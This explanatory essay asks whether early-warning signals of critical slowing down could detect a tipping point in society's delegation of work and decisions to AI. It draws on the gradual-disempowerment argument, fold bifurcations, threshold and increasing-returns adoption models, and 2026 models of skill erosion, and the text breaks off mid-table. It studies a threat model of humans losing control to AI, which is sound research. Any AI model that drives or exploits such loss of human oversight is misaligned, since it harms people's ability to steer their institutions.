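# Can critical slowing down warn of a tipping point in society's delegation to AI?

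## What is critical slowing down?

Critical slowing down is the increasingly slow recovery from small disturbances that some systems show as they near a point at which their usual state disappears. It can be seen in ordinary records of the system, where fluctuations grow larger and each observation becomes more like the one before it. Ecologists and climate scientists look for these signs in lakes, forests and ocean currents, hoping to detect a tipping point ahead of time. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a tipping point as a critical value of some outside condition beyond which a tiny further push produces a large and often irreversible change.

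People are handing a growing share of their work and decisions to AI systems. Suppose that past some point they could not win back the influence they had given up, even if they wanted to. Would data on jobs, public spending or court decisions show any sign of that point before people reached it?

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any machine seizing it. The paper gives two reasons why the economy, the state and culture currently serve human wants fairly well. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.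 In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP.

If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence fades, and the deliberate kind of steering weakens with it. For example, a strike achieves little when the employer has a substitute for the workers. The paper compares this to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens than a state that lives on their taxes. Competition speeds up the process because firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that drop it. Losses of influence also spread from one system to another, as when companies that automation has made rich use their money to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

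This argument describes mechanisms but doesn't establish that a threshold exists. Kulveit and colleagues list where any "key thresholds or tipping points" lie among the open research questions, and they ask for early-warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops. A paper on military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), repeats the request and suggests that something like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment before the worst of it happens. Critical slowing down is an obvious candidate because it requires only a good record of how the system behaves, not a trustworthy model of the whole system, which nobody has for a society.

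A record could track either delegation or human influence. Delegation is the share of tasks or decisions that people hand to AI systems. Human influence is the degree to which people's wants and actions change what the economy, the state and culture produce. Influence can fall while delegation stays the same. A city that lets an AI system plan all its bus routes keeps its influence as long as the council can change the system's aims, switch supplier or put human planners back in charge. The city has lost influence, even though the AI system still plans every route, once the planners have retired, no other supplier can run the network and nobody on the council understands the timetable well enough to object.

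In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same distinction. "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint", they write of permanent disempowerment, because people may keep their decision rights, their replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, the loss becomes permanent only when these are gone too. People who delegate nothing can also lose influence. A translator who never uses AI loses bargaining power once clients start using it. A sudden jump in delegation would therefore not by itself be a point of no return for human influence, but it could lead to one if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions stay tied to what people want because they need human labour.

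### A ball in a valley

The standard picture of a tipping point is a ball rolling through a hilly landscape, slowed as if by syrup so that it never overshoots. The ball's position represents the state of the system, such as the clarity of a lake or the share of its decisions that an industry delegates to AI. The floor of a valley is a stable equilibrium, a state to which the system returns after a small disturbance. A hilltop is an unstable equilibrium, where a perfectly balanced ball would stay in place but the slightest touch would send it away. The hilltops on either side of a valley mark the edges of its basin of attraction, the set of starting positions from which the ball ends up on that valley's floor.

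Small knocks keep moving the ball off the floor, and it rolls back each time. The recovery rate is how fast a small deviation dies out, and it depends on how sharply the ground curves upward around the floor. With a recovery rate of 0.5 per week, about 61% of a deviation is left after one week and 37% after two. The recovery time is the inverse of the rate, which here is two weeks.

The landscape also changes, but slowly. A control parameter is an outside condition that reshapes it, such as the amount of fertiliser washing into a lake, or the quality or price of AI. Suppose a slow change in this parameter makes the valley shallower. The ball stays near the valley floor for a long time, but it takes longer to return there after a push. At a certain value of the control parameter, called the fold, the valley floor meets the neighbouring hilltop, both vanish, and the ball rolls into another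 valley. Critical slowing down is the fall of the recovery rate towards zero as the control parameter approaches the fold.

A hypothetical case shows why tracking recovery time can be useful. A country's tax offices let AI decide 30% of their audits, and occasional scandals push the share down to 25%. The share takes two months to return to about 30% after the first scandal, four months after the second, and eight months after the third. Someone who watched only the usual level would see 30% throughout and conclude that nothing was changing.

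### From the recovery rate to variance and autocorrelation

Nobody can disturb a whole society by a known amount and time its recovery, so the usual method infers the recovery rate from the fluctuations that random shocks cause in every system. It relies mainly on two statistics, both of which follow from a single equation.

Let y be the deviation from the equilibrium, k the recovery rate and s the strength of the random shocks, or noise. Close to the equilibrium, the pull back towards it is proportional to the deviation, so

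dy = −k y dt + s dW

where dt is a short stretch of time and dW stands for white noise, a stream of random pushes that have no connection with one another and whose variance over the time dt is dt. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a review of warning methods for climate tipping points, start from this linear equation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use it for the large Atlantic current that carries warm water northwards.

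Call the variance of the deviations V. During the time dt the pull multiplies every deviation by (1 − k dt), which takes about 2kV dt off the variance. The shocks meanwhile add s² dt. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, the loss equals the gain, so 2kV = s², and therefore

variance = s²/(2k).

For the second statistic, compare two neighbouring observations. Over one time step a deviation shrinks by the factor exp(−k × time step), and the shocks that arrive during the step have nothing to do with where the system stood at its beginning. The next observation is thus the present one times this factor, plus fresh noise. That makes the factor itself the correlation between each observation and the one before it:

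lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−k × time step).

As k falls to zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation rises to 1. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) notes that ecologists sometimes describe the rising autocorrelation as a rising memory. A system that recovers slowly still carries most of yesterday's disturbance today, and its variance grows because new shocks arrive before the old ones have died out. Statistics that should rise as the recovery rate falls are called early-warning indicators.

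The shock strength s appears in the formula for the variance but not in the one for the autocorrelation. If the shocks double in strength and the recovery rate stays the same, the variance quadruples while the autocorrelation doesn't change. A rise in variance alone may therefore mean only that the shocks have become stronger. The autocorrelation has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the time step. A system with a recovery rate of 2 per month has an autocorrelation of 0.14 in monthly figures and practically zero in yearly ones.

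Analysts can also use the second formula to estimate the recovery rate from the measured autocorrelation. Du Plessis and colleagues take the logarithm of the autocorrelation, divide it by the time step and change the sign. An autocorrelation of 0.67 with a time step of 1 gives a recovery rate of 0.4.

### A worked example of the fold

The simplest equation that contains a fold is

dx/dt = a − x²

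with x for the state and a for the control parameter. When a is positive, x stops changing at two values, √a and −√a. Slightly above √a the state falls and slightly below it the state rises, so √a is stable. Around −√a every small deviation grows, so that equilibrium is unstable.

We can find the recovery rate by writing the state as x = √a + y, with y small. The right-hand side becomes a − (√a + y)², which equals −2√a·y − y². Because y is small, y² is negligible, so dy/dt ≈ −2√a·y and the recovery rate is 2√a. When a reaches zero, the two equilibria meet at x = 0 and the recovery rate is also zero. When a is negative, there is no equilibrium, and the state falls from every starting point.

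With a shock strength of 0.1 and one observation per unit of time, the two formulas give these values on the way to the fold:

| Control parameter a | Stable equilibrium | Recovery rate | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.0025 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0125 | 0.67 |

The variance has grown fivefold by the last row, but most of the growth comes late because of the square root. At a = 0.25, the control parameter has covered three quarters of the distance from 1 to the fold, but the recovery rate has only halved. If a fell at a steady pace and reached the fold after a hundred years, the last row would describe year 96.

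The square of the recovery rate is 4a, so when a falls at a constant rate, the square falls in a straight line, which can in principle be extended to estimate when it will reach zero. Du Plessis and colleagues discuss such forecasts and several ways they fail. The line stays straight only near the fold, and only while the control parameter keeps changing at the same rate in the same direction.

The stable equilibrium also moves, from 1 to 0.2 in the table, so a record of x would contain a downward trend as well as fluctuations. Because a trend alone inflates both indicators, analysts have to subtract it before computing them, a step called detrending.

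The equation a − x² describes the system only near the fold, not where it goes afterwards. Fang and colleagues use a fuller equation, which in its simplest form is dx/dt = x − x³ + φ, where φ is the control parameter. For φ between about −0.385 and 0.385, it has two stable equilibria, one high and one low. Suppose the system starts in the high one, at x = 1 with φ = 0, and φ slowly falls. The equilibrium slides down to x = 0.58 while the recovery rate, 3x² − 1, falls from 2 to zero. At φ = −0.385 the high equilibrium vanishes and the state drops to the low one, at about −1.15. Raising φ back to −0.38 does not restore the high state, because the low equilibrium persists until φ reaches +0.385. This lag is called hysteresis, and it gives "point of no return" a definite meaning, which is that the system can return in principle, but only through a much larger change in conditions than it would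 have taken to prevent the drop.

### Where the method came from

The idea began in physics. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) traces it to Léon Van Hove's work on magnets near the Curie point, the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Lev Landau and Isaak Khalatnikov described the slowing mathematically, and Pierre Hohenberg and Bertrand Halperin later developed a general theory of it. In 1984 Christian Wissel applied the idea to systems described by a few variables, such as animal populations, and found the same slowing near a fold.

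The idea did not transfer exactly from physics to ecology. In physics, critical slowing down is associated with continuous transitions, in which the magnetism fades smoothly to zero, whereas ecologists mostly worry about abrupt collapses. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that a fold corresponds instead to the physical limit beyond which a state that is no longer the most stable one cannot persist at all. Relaxation slows there too, so the method still applies in this narrower sense.

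Critical slowing down was useful in ecology because it connects two meanings of resilience that C. S. Holling had distinguished. One is the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium. The other is the size of the shock it can absorb before it ends up in a different state. People who fear a collapse care about the second, but only the first is easy to estimate. Near a fold, the two shrink together. In the equation dx/dt = a − x², the distance from the stable to the unstable equilibrium is 2√a, which is also the recovery rate. A slow recovery can therefore indicate a small margin of safety, at least where the system has this form.

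In 2006, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used lake models to show that rising variance could precede a collapse. Two years later, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the Earth's past. Marten Scheffer and nine co-authors, including Carpenter, Brock and Dakos, reviewed the evidence in *Nature* in 2009. They argued that systems behave in much the same way close to a fold, whatever they are made of, so similar signals might appear before climate shifts, epileptic seizures and market crashes. Most later work on the subject builds on that paper. By contrast, the phrase "tipping point" first described abrupt changes in society, and the natural sciences adopted it later, according to Fang and colleagues.

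Physicists have since measured the slowing directly. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, used a laser, which emits light only when the power pumped into it exceeds a threshold. They disturbed the light in the cavity with kicks lasting a microsecond, timed the response, and averaged over many kicks because single responses varied widely. The average response lasted longest exactly at the threshold. These short kicks gave no warning while the laser was still dark, but kicks of 2.5 microseconds did, because the response to them lengthened as the pump power rose and peaked at 98% of the threshold. The recovery rate goes to zero at the laser's threshold in the same way as at a fold, although the laser's two equilibria swap stability instead of vanishing.

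### What a usable warning needs

Du Plessis and colleagues observe that researchers do not always state the method's assumptions, and that breaking even one can produce a false alarm or a missed warning. Their list of four assumptions, combined with experience from lasers and ecology, gives five conditions: an equilibrium that loses stability, slow change, small noise, a variable that shows the slowing, and a long stationary record.

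A system can only recover if it has an equilibrium to return to. The equilibrium may move, as it does in the worked example, but the system has to stay close to it. If delegation climbs year after year with no level at which it would settle under present conditions, a recovery rate has no meaning. For slowing to warn of a tipping point, the equilibrium must also be heading for a loss of stability, and slowing alone doesn't prove that it is. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) collects cases in which a system slows down and then changes smoothly, with no threshold. It also collects abrupt shifts that no slowing precedes, and some losses of human influence could be like this.

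Change is slow when the system can settle many times while the control parameter barely moves. Marconi and colleagues tested faster change by ramping up the pump power of their laser at various speeds while repeatedly disturbing it. The faster the ramp, the further past the threshold the slowest recovery occurred, so the warning peaked too late to be useful. Theory predicted overshoots of 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4% for three ramps, each twice as fast as the last, and the measurements partly agreed. For delegation, the control parameter is the quality or price of AI, and whether a warning comes in time depends on how fast that changes compared with how fast firms and public offices adjust.

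The noise has to be small because both formulas assume that the system stays near the valley floor. The unstable equilibrium lies 40 standard deviations from the stable one in the first row of the table, but fewer than four in the last. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give a formula for the average wait until a random shock throws the system out of its valley. With the numbers of the worked example, the wait is about 10¹⁵ time steps at a = 0.25 and roughly 130 at a = 0.04. Close to the fold, a random shock may therefore well tip the system before it reaches the fold. The shocks should also be independent of one another. If they come in runs, as recessions and news stories do, they raise the autocorrelation even if the system's recovery hasn't slowed.

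Not every variable shows the slowing. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model with young fish, adult fish and predators. Before a fold, variance and autocorrelation rose only in the number of young fish, and only when the shocks hit the young alone. An earlier attempt to detect slowing in the laser failed because the experimenters disturbed the pump power, which below the threshold acts on a part of the laser that recovers at the same speed however near the threshold is. A statistician tracking the wage share of national income could likewise see it return to normal at its usual pace while another part of the economy approaches a tipping point.

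The indicators are supposed to rise over the record, but computing them requires data that are roughly stationary. Analysts therefore slide a window along the series and compute the indicators inside it. Within each window, the mean, variance and autocorrelation should hardly change, but the window must be long enough to contain many recoveries. The whole record must hold enough windows to distinguish a trend from chance, with the same thing measured in the same way throughout. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used 50-year windows on about 150 years of sea temperatures, and judged that the conditions for an early warning were only marginally met. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so records of its use are much shorter.

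## When does adopting a technology have two stable states?

Critical slowing down can warn of a fold in delegation only if one exists, and a fold requires bistability, meaning two stable equilibria under the same outside conditions. The share of tasks that people delegate must stay between 0% and 100%, so if one stable share disappears at a fold, there must be another in that range, and both exist just before the fold. For example, with AI of a given quality and price, a bistable industry could settle at 10% delegation or at 90%, depending on its past.

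Since at least the 1970s, economists and sociologists have studied how two stable states can arise. In their models of neighbourhoods, riots and competing technologies, a choice becomes more attractive as more people make it.

### Thresholds

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) imagined a neighbourhood where everyone wants to live unless the other racial group there is too large. In his first example there are 100 white and 50 Black people. The most tolerant members of each group accept being outnumbered two to one, the median member accepts equal numbers, and the least tolerant accept nobody from the other group. A mixture of the 25 most tolerant people from each group would suit everyone in it, but it attracts outsiders, eventually more from one group than the other. The least tolerant members of the smaller group then leave, which shrinks that group further and drives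 out the next least tolerant. The only stable outcomes are an all-white neighbourhood and an all-Black one.

If the two groups are equal in size and people are more tolerant, a mixture of 80 people from each group is also stable. Even then, a neighbourhood that starts with only one group stays that way unless more than a quarter of the other group moves in at the same time. The tipping point also need not be near the share that a typical resident tolerates. A survey of how much delegation people would accept might therefore be a poor guide to where delegation tips.

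Schelling remarked that "residence" in this model could just as well mean membership of an office or a job. For example, an insurer might hand half its claims to AI. Some of the remaining staff might then leave because they have fewer colleagues to learn from and fewer senior posts to hope for. If the insurer gave their claims to AI as well, more staff would leave.

There is good evidence of such behaviour in neighbourhoods. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* uses US census data from 1970 to 2000 and finds that in most cities white residents left at a sharply higher rate once the minority share passed a point between 5% and 20%. There is only an argument that offices using AI behave this way. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would leave fewer skilled people and make automation more likely.

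In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) extended Schelling's idea to any yes-or-no decision. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must join before that person does. In his example, 100 people stand in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2, the riot would end with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

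Granovetter's rule for this process is

share in the next round = F(share now)

where F(x) is the fraction of people whose threshold is x or less. An equilibrium is a share that F leaves unchanged. When the thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the result depends on how widely they spread. As the standard deviation grows, the equilibrium rises gradually to about six rioters. At a standard deviation of roughly 12.2 it meets an unstable equilibrium and vanishes, and nearly everyone riots. This is a fold, with the spread of the thresholds as the control parameter. If people also go home when the crowd shrinks, the fold comes with slowing too. Each round multiplies a small deviation by the slope of F at the equilibrium, and the slope reaches 1 exactly where the two equilibria meet.

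In delegation to AI, a firm's threshold may depend on how many of its rivals have switched, but only if their switching changes what the firm gains from AI or what it can afford. If AI saves a translation agency €20 per document regardless of what other agencies do, that saving doesn't create a threshold. Falling prices can create one. While most agencies employ people, prices cover human wages, and an owner who prefers human translators can keep them. Once most agencies have switched and cut their prices, the same owner may have to switch or close. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could work this way, but they don't estimate how strong it is.

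### Increasing returns

Some technologies get better as more people use them. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models competition between two such technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive in random order, and each makes a permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption of a technology raises its payoff for later buyers.

For example, suppose buyers who prefer A initially get 10 from it and 6 from B, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. These buyers will switch to B once it is more than (10 − 6)/0.1 = 40 adoptions ahead. If the other buyers have the same payoffs with A and B reversed, everyone will choose the leader once either technology is more than 40 adoptions ahead. Until then, the lead changes randomly, like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses. Someone who knows all the payoffs can predict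 that one technology will win, but not which one.

The technology that wins may be the worse one. In a numerical example in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B. Everyone therefore chooses A, although B would give a higher payoff after 30 adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that a technology usually has an owner who can pay people to start using it. They calculate that with 100 adopters, the owner of B could spend up to 2,090 on this, against 1,450 for the owner of A.

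An AI company can use this remedy by selling below cost to its first customers and earning the money back later. Nobody owns human work as a whole, so no company has the same reason to subsidise it, although a government might.

Arthur's race doesn't fit the picture of a ball in a valley very well, because it starts evenly balanced and has no equilibrium that slowly loses its stability. He thought that in practice people more often adopt a technology because it suits present conditions, adapt their equipment and habits to it, and keep using it after conditions have changed. British railways, for instance, kept a gauge that Arthur considered far too narrow. Offices organised around human staff could be in this position now, and offices organised around AI could be in it later. An insurer that has rewritten its forms, contracts and job descriptions for AI would pay heavily to change them back.

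However, rebuilt workflows make each firm reluctant to reverse its own decision regardless of what other firms do, so they don't create a collective tipping point on their own. If firms differ in when they find it worthwhile to switch, total delegation rises smoothly as AI gets cheaper, but doesn't fall as much when AI gets more expensive. The increase would be hard to undo even though no equilibrium disappeared at a fold.

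### Network effects and installed base

A telephone is more useful when more people have one. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) analyses how such network effects affect the switch from an old standard to a new one. The installed base is the group of people who already use the old standard. The first to leave it suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so a better standard may never get started, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. They also describe excess momentum, in which enough people leave to strand those who remain, and the switch can go ahead even when it shouldn't.

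*Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a survey of this field, describes competition between incompatible networks as unstable at first and sensitive to random events, until the market tips to a monopoly and becomes hard for newcomers to enter. An early lead isn't always decisive, though. Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the VHS format outsold it within months of arriving in 1977, mainly because its tapes could record for longer.

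Companies that deal with one another might face network effects in delegation. A firm whose AI agent places orders in a machine-readable format gains little while its suppliers still take orders by telephone, but once most suppliers have closed their telephone lines, a firm with human buyers struggles. Inertia may be weaker here than with video recorders, because an AI system that can read ordinary emails is compatible with human partners from the beginning. The first firms to delegate therefore avoid much of the usual disadvantage of adopting early. The last firms with human buyers could still be stranded.

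### A model with two stable states

One equation can represent all these influences. It belongs to a family of models that physicists developed for magnets and that, as *Emergence* (2025) recounts, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud proposed for tipping points and hysteresis in society. The equation is

dx/dt = F(b + Jx) − x, with F(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−βu)).

Here x is the share of people who delegate, b is the private benefit of delegating when nobody else does, and J is the extra benefit when everybody does. People differ in their reluctance to delegate, and F(u) is the fraction whose reluctance is below u, so F(b + Jx) is the share who would currently choose to delegate. People reconsider their choice on average once per unit of time, which moves x towards F(b + Jx). The steepness β of F is higher when people are more alike in their reluctance.

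At an equilibrium, x = F(b + Jx). To find the recovery rate, add a small deviation y to x. The slope of the logistic curve F at that point is βx(1 − x), so the share who want to delegate grows by βJx(1 − x)·y, while the last term of the equation contributes −y. Together they give dy/dt = −[1 − βJx(1 − x)]·y, and therefore

recovery rate = 1 − βJx(1 − x).

Two stable states require βJ above 4. The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals 1/4, so if βJ is below 4, the recovery rate is positive at every share and every equilibrium is stable. There can then be only one equilibrium, because two stable equilibria always have an unstable one between them. If βJ is above 4, there can be two stable states. For example, if b = −J/2, a delegating share of 50% is an unstable equilibrium. A slightly lower share falls to one stable state, and a slightly higher share rises to another.

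4/β is about 2.2 standard deviations of reluctance to delegate. If reluctance varies between firms with a standard deviation of €10 per hour of work, then for two stable states to exist, delegating must be worth at least €22 per hour more to each firm when all the others delegate than when none do.

When βJ = 6, the recovery rate is zero where x(1 − x) = 1/6, which puts the folds at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. Solving the equilibrium condition for the private benefit gives βb = ln(x/(1 − x)) − βJx, which is −2.58 at the first fold and −3.42 at the second. Two stable states exist for every βb between these values. At βb = −3, for example, an industry can settle at 7% or 93% adoption.

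If AI improves slowly from βb = −3.24, with the industry in the low state, the share that delegates rises from 5% to 10% at βb = −2.80 and 21% at −2.58. At that point the low state disappears, and the share climbs to 96% without further improvement in AI. To reverse this, the private benefit would have to fall until βb = −3.42, where the share drops from 79% to about 4%.

The equation also helps sort the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues list. A company can copy an AI system but has to train each new employee, and AI escapes the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to human labour. These advantages don't depend on what other firms do, so they belong in b. They can push an industry towards a fold but can't create one. The decline in human skills belongs at least partly in J, because each firm that stops training people makes it harder for other firms to hire them.

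### Forces against a second stable state

Crowding reduces J. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In his model, two technologies with diminishing returns share the market because buyers turn to the one that is behind. If widespread delegation drives up the price of chips and electricity, or makes human service a selling point, each new delegator makes others less likely to delegate. With a pull of βJ = 6, crowding that subtracts 2.5 leaves only one stable state. If crowding outweighs the pull, the recovery rate exceeds 1 and delegation returns to equilibrium faster than it would if people ignored one another. Gains from experience can also run out, and Arthur notes that two technologies may then coexist even though both improved with use at first.

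The more people differ in their reluctance, the lower β is. Doubling the spread of reluctance lowers βJ from 6 to 3 and removes both folds, leaving one stable state. Granovetter's riot example is consistent with this, although the riot breaks out when thresholds become more diverse. Greater diversity again leaves only one stable state, and the riot breaks out because the crowd was in the low state, which disappears.

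Regulation can change which states are stable. Schelling found that admitting at most 40 white residents could make a mixed neighbourhood stable, but that in other cases a limit on numbers or ratios did nothing or removed a stable state. Suppose the law caps delegation to AI at 60% of decisions. With βJ = 6, this cap doesn't prevent tipping, because the fold at 21% remains, but the share delegated jumps to 60% instead of 96%. The jump is also easier to reverse, since the share returns to the low state when βb falls to −3.19 instead of −3.42.

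The effect of organised resistance depends on its timing. If unions, customers and professional bodies push back harder as delegation spreads, they reduce J, as crowding does. A single large campaign leaves both stable states in place and tries to move people from one to the other. Schelling thought that getting "over the hump" often takes concerted action or a large disturbance. Arthur warned that under increasing returns, small subsidies would be wasted because they would not revive the losing technology, while large ones would drive out the winner.

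### An S-curve without a tipping point

When these forces bring βJ down to 3, delegation has one stable state for every value of b. As AI improves, the share follows a smooth S-curve, slow at first, fastest at 50% and slow again near the top. If AI gets worse, the share goes back down the same curve. Yet the recovery rate changes a great deal along the way:

| Share who delegate | Recovery rate at βJ = 6 | Recovery rate at βJ = 3 |
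|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 30% | unstable | 0.37 |
| 50% | unstable | 0.25 |
| 70% | unstable | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

At the midpoint of the smooth curve, the recovery rate is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. With one observation per unit of time and shocks of constant strength, the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.42 at 5% delegation to 0.78 at 50%, and the variance more than triples. An industry with βJ = 6 has almost the same autocorrelation, 0.79, at 15% delegation, where it is close to a real fold.

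The slowing is real and comes from people's influence on one another. At the midpoint, every 100 people who start to delegate for their own reasons draw in another 75, who draw in about 56 more, and so on to a total of 400. This influence makes the S-curve four times as steep there as it would otherwise be, and makes a random deviation take four times as long to die out.

Extrapolation would make the false alarm worse. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero. If an analyst measured the recovery rate at 20% and 30% delegation in the smooth case and drew a line through the two squares, they would predict a fold at βb = −1.50. That is the midpoint of the S-curve, where there is no fold and the recovery rate starts to rise again.

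*Theory of collective opinion shifts*, by Michard and Bouchaud, applies a closely related model to the spread of mobile phones in Europe in the 1990s, the fall in European birth rates after 1950, and the way applause dies out after concerts. In the model, imitation below a critical strength only makes a smooth curve steeper, while stronger imitation produces a jump with hysteresis. Michard and Bouchaud tested the model by comparing the peak speed of each change with how long the peak lasted. If countries differed only in how diverse their people were, halving the duration would double the peak speed. With imitation close to the critical strength, halving the duration would raise the peak speed by a factor of only about 1.6. All three data sets were close to the second prediction, although the measurements were noisy. Phones and birth rates changed quickly but continuously, and only some of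 the applause stopped abruptly. Mobile phones thus seem to have spread with a good deal of imitation but no tipping point.

An S-curve can arise without any influence. If J is zero, the share is F(b), which is S-shaped because a few people are eager, most are in the middle and a few hold out. *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) also makes the point that independent choices add up to a continuous curve. Word of mouth can produce an S-curve too. If people adopt a tool when they meet someone who uses it, then dx/dt = r·x(1 − x), where r is how fast the word spreads. The share x follows a logistic curve over time, and full adoption is the only stable state.

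A smooth curve doesn't rule out folds either. Translation, accounting and insurance could each tip abruptly at a different price of AI, and national statistics that add them up would still show a gradual rise. A better test would be whether delegation goes back down the same path after AI becomes more expensive. If it does, a fold is unlikely, but if it doesn't, the cause may be either a fold or that each firm has rebuilt its offices and doesn't want to pay to do it again.

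## Do models of reliance on AI contain a tipping point?

Delegation has two stable states only if people who delegate make it much more attractive for others to do the same. In several models published in 2026, this effect comes from the loss of skill. People who hand their work to AI practise less and get worse at doing it unaided, so AI looks better by comparison. If they later want to stop, they need skills they no longer have. This also matters for human influence, because people who can no longer do the work have lost one of the replacement options that Sienicki and Sienicki consider essential for reversing course.

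The models differ in whether skill loss produces a tipping point at all, and in whether recovery slows down before it.

### Copying whoever does better

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who do the same kind of task, either unaided or with AI. The value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Work done with AI has a fixed benefit b, whoever does it. A person's skill rises towards 1 while they work unaided and decays towards 0 while they use AI.

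From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and may copy how they work. Someone whose work is worth 0.5 has a 66% chance of copying a colleague whose work is worth 0.9, and a 50% chance of copying one whose work is worth the same. Because people compare only results, a long-standing AI user may copy an expert who works unaided and then find that their own unaided work is worth very little.

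If x is the share of people who use AI, these rules give

dx/dt = 0.8·x(1 − x)(b − h)

where h is the average skill of those who work unaided. Time runs in units of the average interval between two such comparisons, for which Lambiotte suggests a week as an illustration. In words, delegation grows when AI does better than the people who still work without it.

If nobody uses AI, everyone has a skill of 1, so others imitate a first user only if b exceeds 1. When b is below 1, a small group of users shrinks at the rate 0.8(1 − b), which is 0.32 per week at b = 0.6 and 0.08 at b = 0.9. This recovery rate reaches zero at b = 1, where the state without AI swaps stability with an unstable equilibrium, as the laser's equilibria do at its threshold.

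The way back is harder. Suppose that everyone uses AI and has lost all skill, and that one person stops. With Lambiotte's relearning rate of 0.2 per week, this holdout has a skill of 1 − exp(−0.2t) after t weeks, which is 18% after one week and 63% after five. But all the colleagues use AI, so each weekly comparison has roughly an even chance of drawing the holdout back. The chance of lasting t weeks is about exp(−0.5t), and the average skill over the time that a holdout lasts is

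0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29.

If this average exceeds b, each holdout converts more than one colleague before giving up, and unaided work spreads. The exact threshold is 0.32, because holdouts who have regained more skill are less likely to give up. For any b between 0.32 and 1, the population has two stable states, one without AI and one in which everyone uses it. If people never lost skill, both thresholds would be 1 and this range would disappear.

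These limits depend on how fast people relearn, but not on how fast they forget. If people relearn twice as fast, the lower limit rises to 0.49. Faster forgetting still makes it easier to fall into the state of full use. At b = 0.6, the unstable equilibrium between the two states lies at 71% adoption if people forget at a rate of 0.1 per week, and at 48% if the rate is 0.4.

Lambiotte then lets people choose at random in 2% of their comparisons, out of curiosity or because a tool is temporarily unavailable. At any time, a few people therefore use AI and a few do without it. This turns the ends of the range into true folds, at b = 0.82 as b rises and b = 0.48 as b falls. With 0.5% random choices, the folds are at 0.91 and 0.40.

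The share of AI users and the average skill don't always determine where such a population ends up. Lambiotte simulated several populations at b = 0.6 that all started with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6. Everyone eventually gave up AI when most of the people working unaided were skilled, but everyone ended up using it when AI users held most of the skill. Skill had about three times as much effect on the outcome if it belonged to someone who worked unaided, because AI users keep losing skill until they stop using AI.

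### Crowding and the timing of the slowdown

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, analyse a closely related game in which AI-assisted work loses value as it spreads, because the results become more alike. Its value is b − cx, where c is the strength of this crowding. In the simplest version, the average skill s of the population moves towards 1 − x at a rate of 0.05, while the share of AI users follows

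dx/dt = x(1 − x)(b − cx − s) + m(1 − 2x)

where m is the rate at which people switch at random.

Once skill has settled at 1 − x, the middle bracket equals b − 1 + (1 − c)x. If c is below 1, each new AI user makes AI relatively more attractive, because lost skill lowers the value of unaided work by more than crowding lowers the value of AI. The difference 1 − c corresponds to the social pull J in the general adoption model. Random switching counteracts this pull, and two stable states can exist only if 1 − c exceeds 8m.

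With c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, the folds lie at b = 0.925 and b = 0.325. Linearising both equations around the state with few AI users gives the following recovery rates, in the model's units of time:

| Benefit of AI, b | Share who use AI | Slowest recovery rate | Recovery rate of delegation if skills stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 0.049 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 0.047 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.030 | 0.09 |
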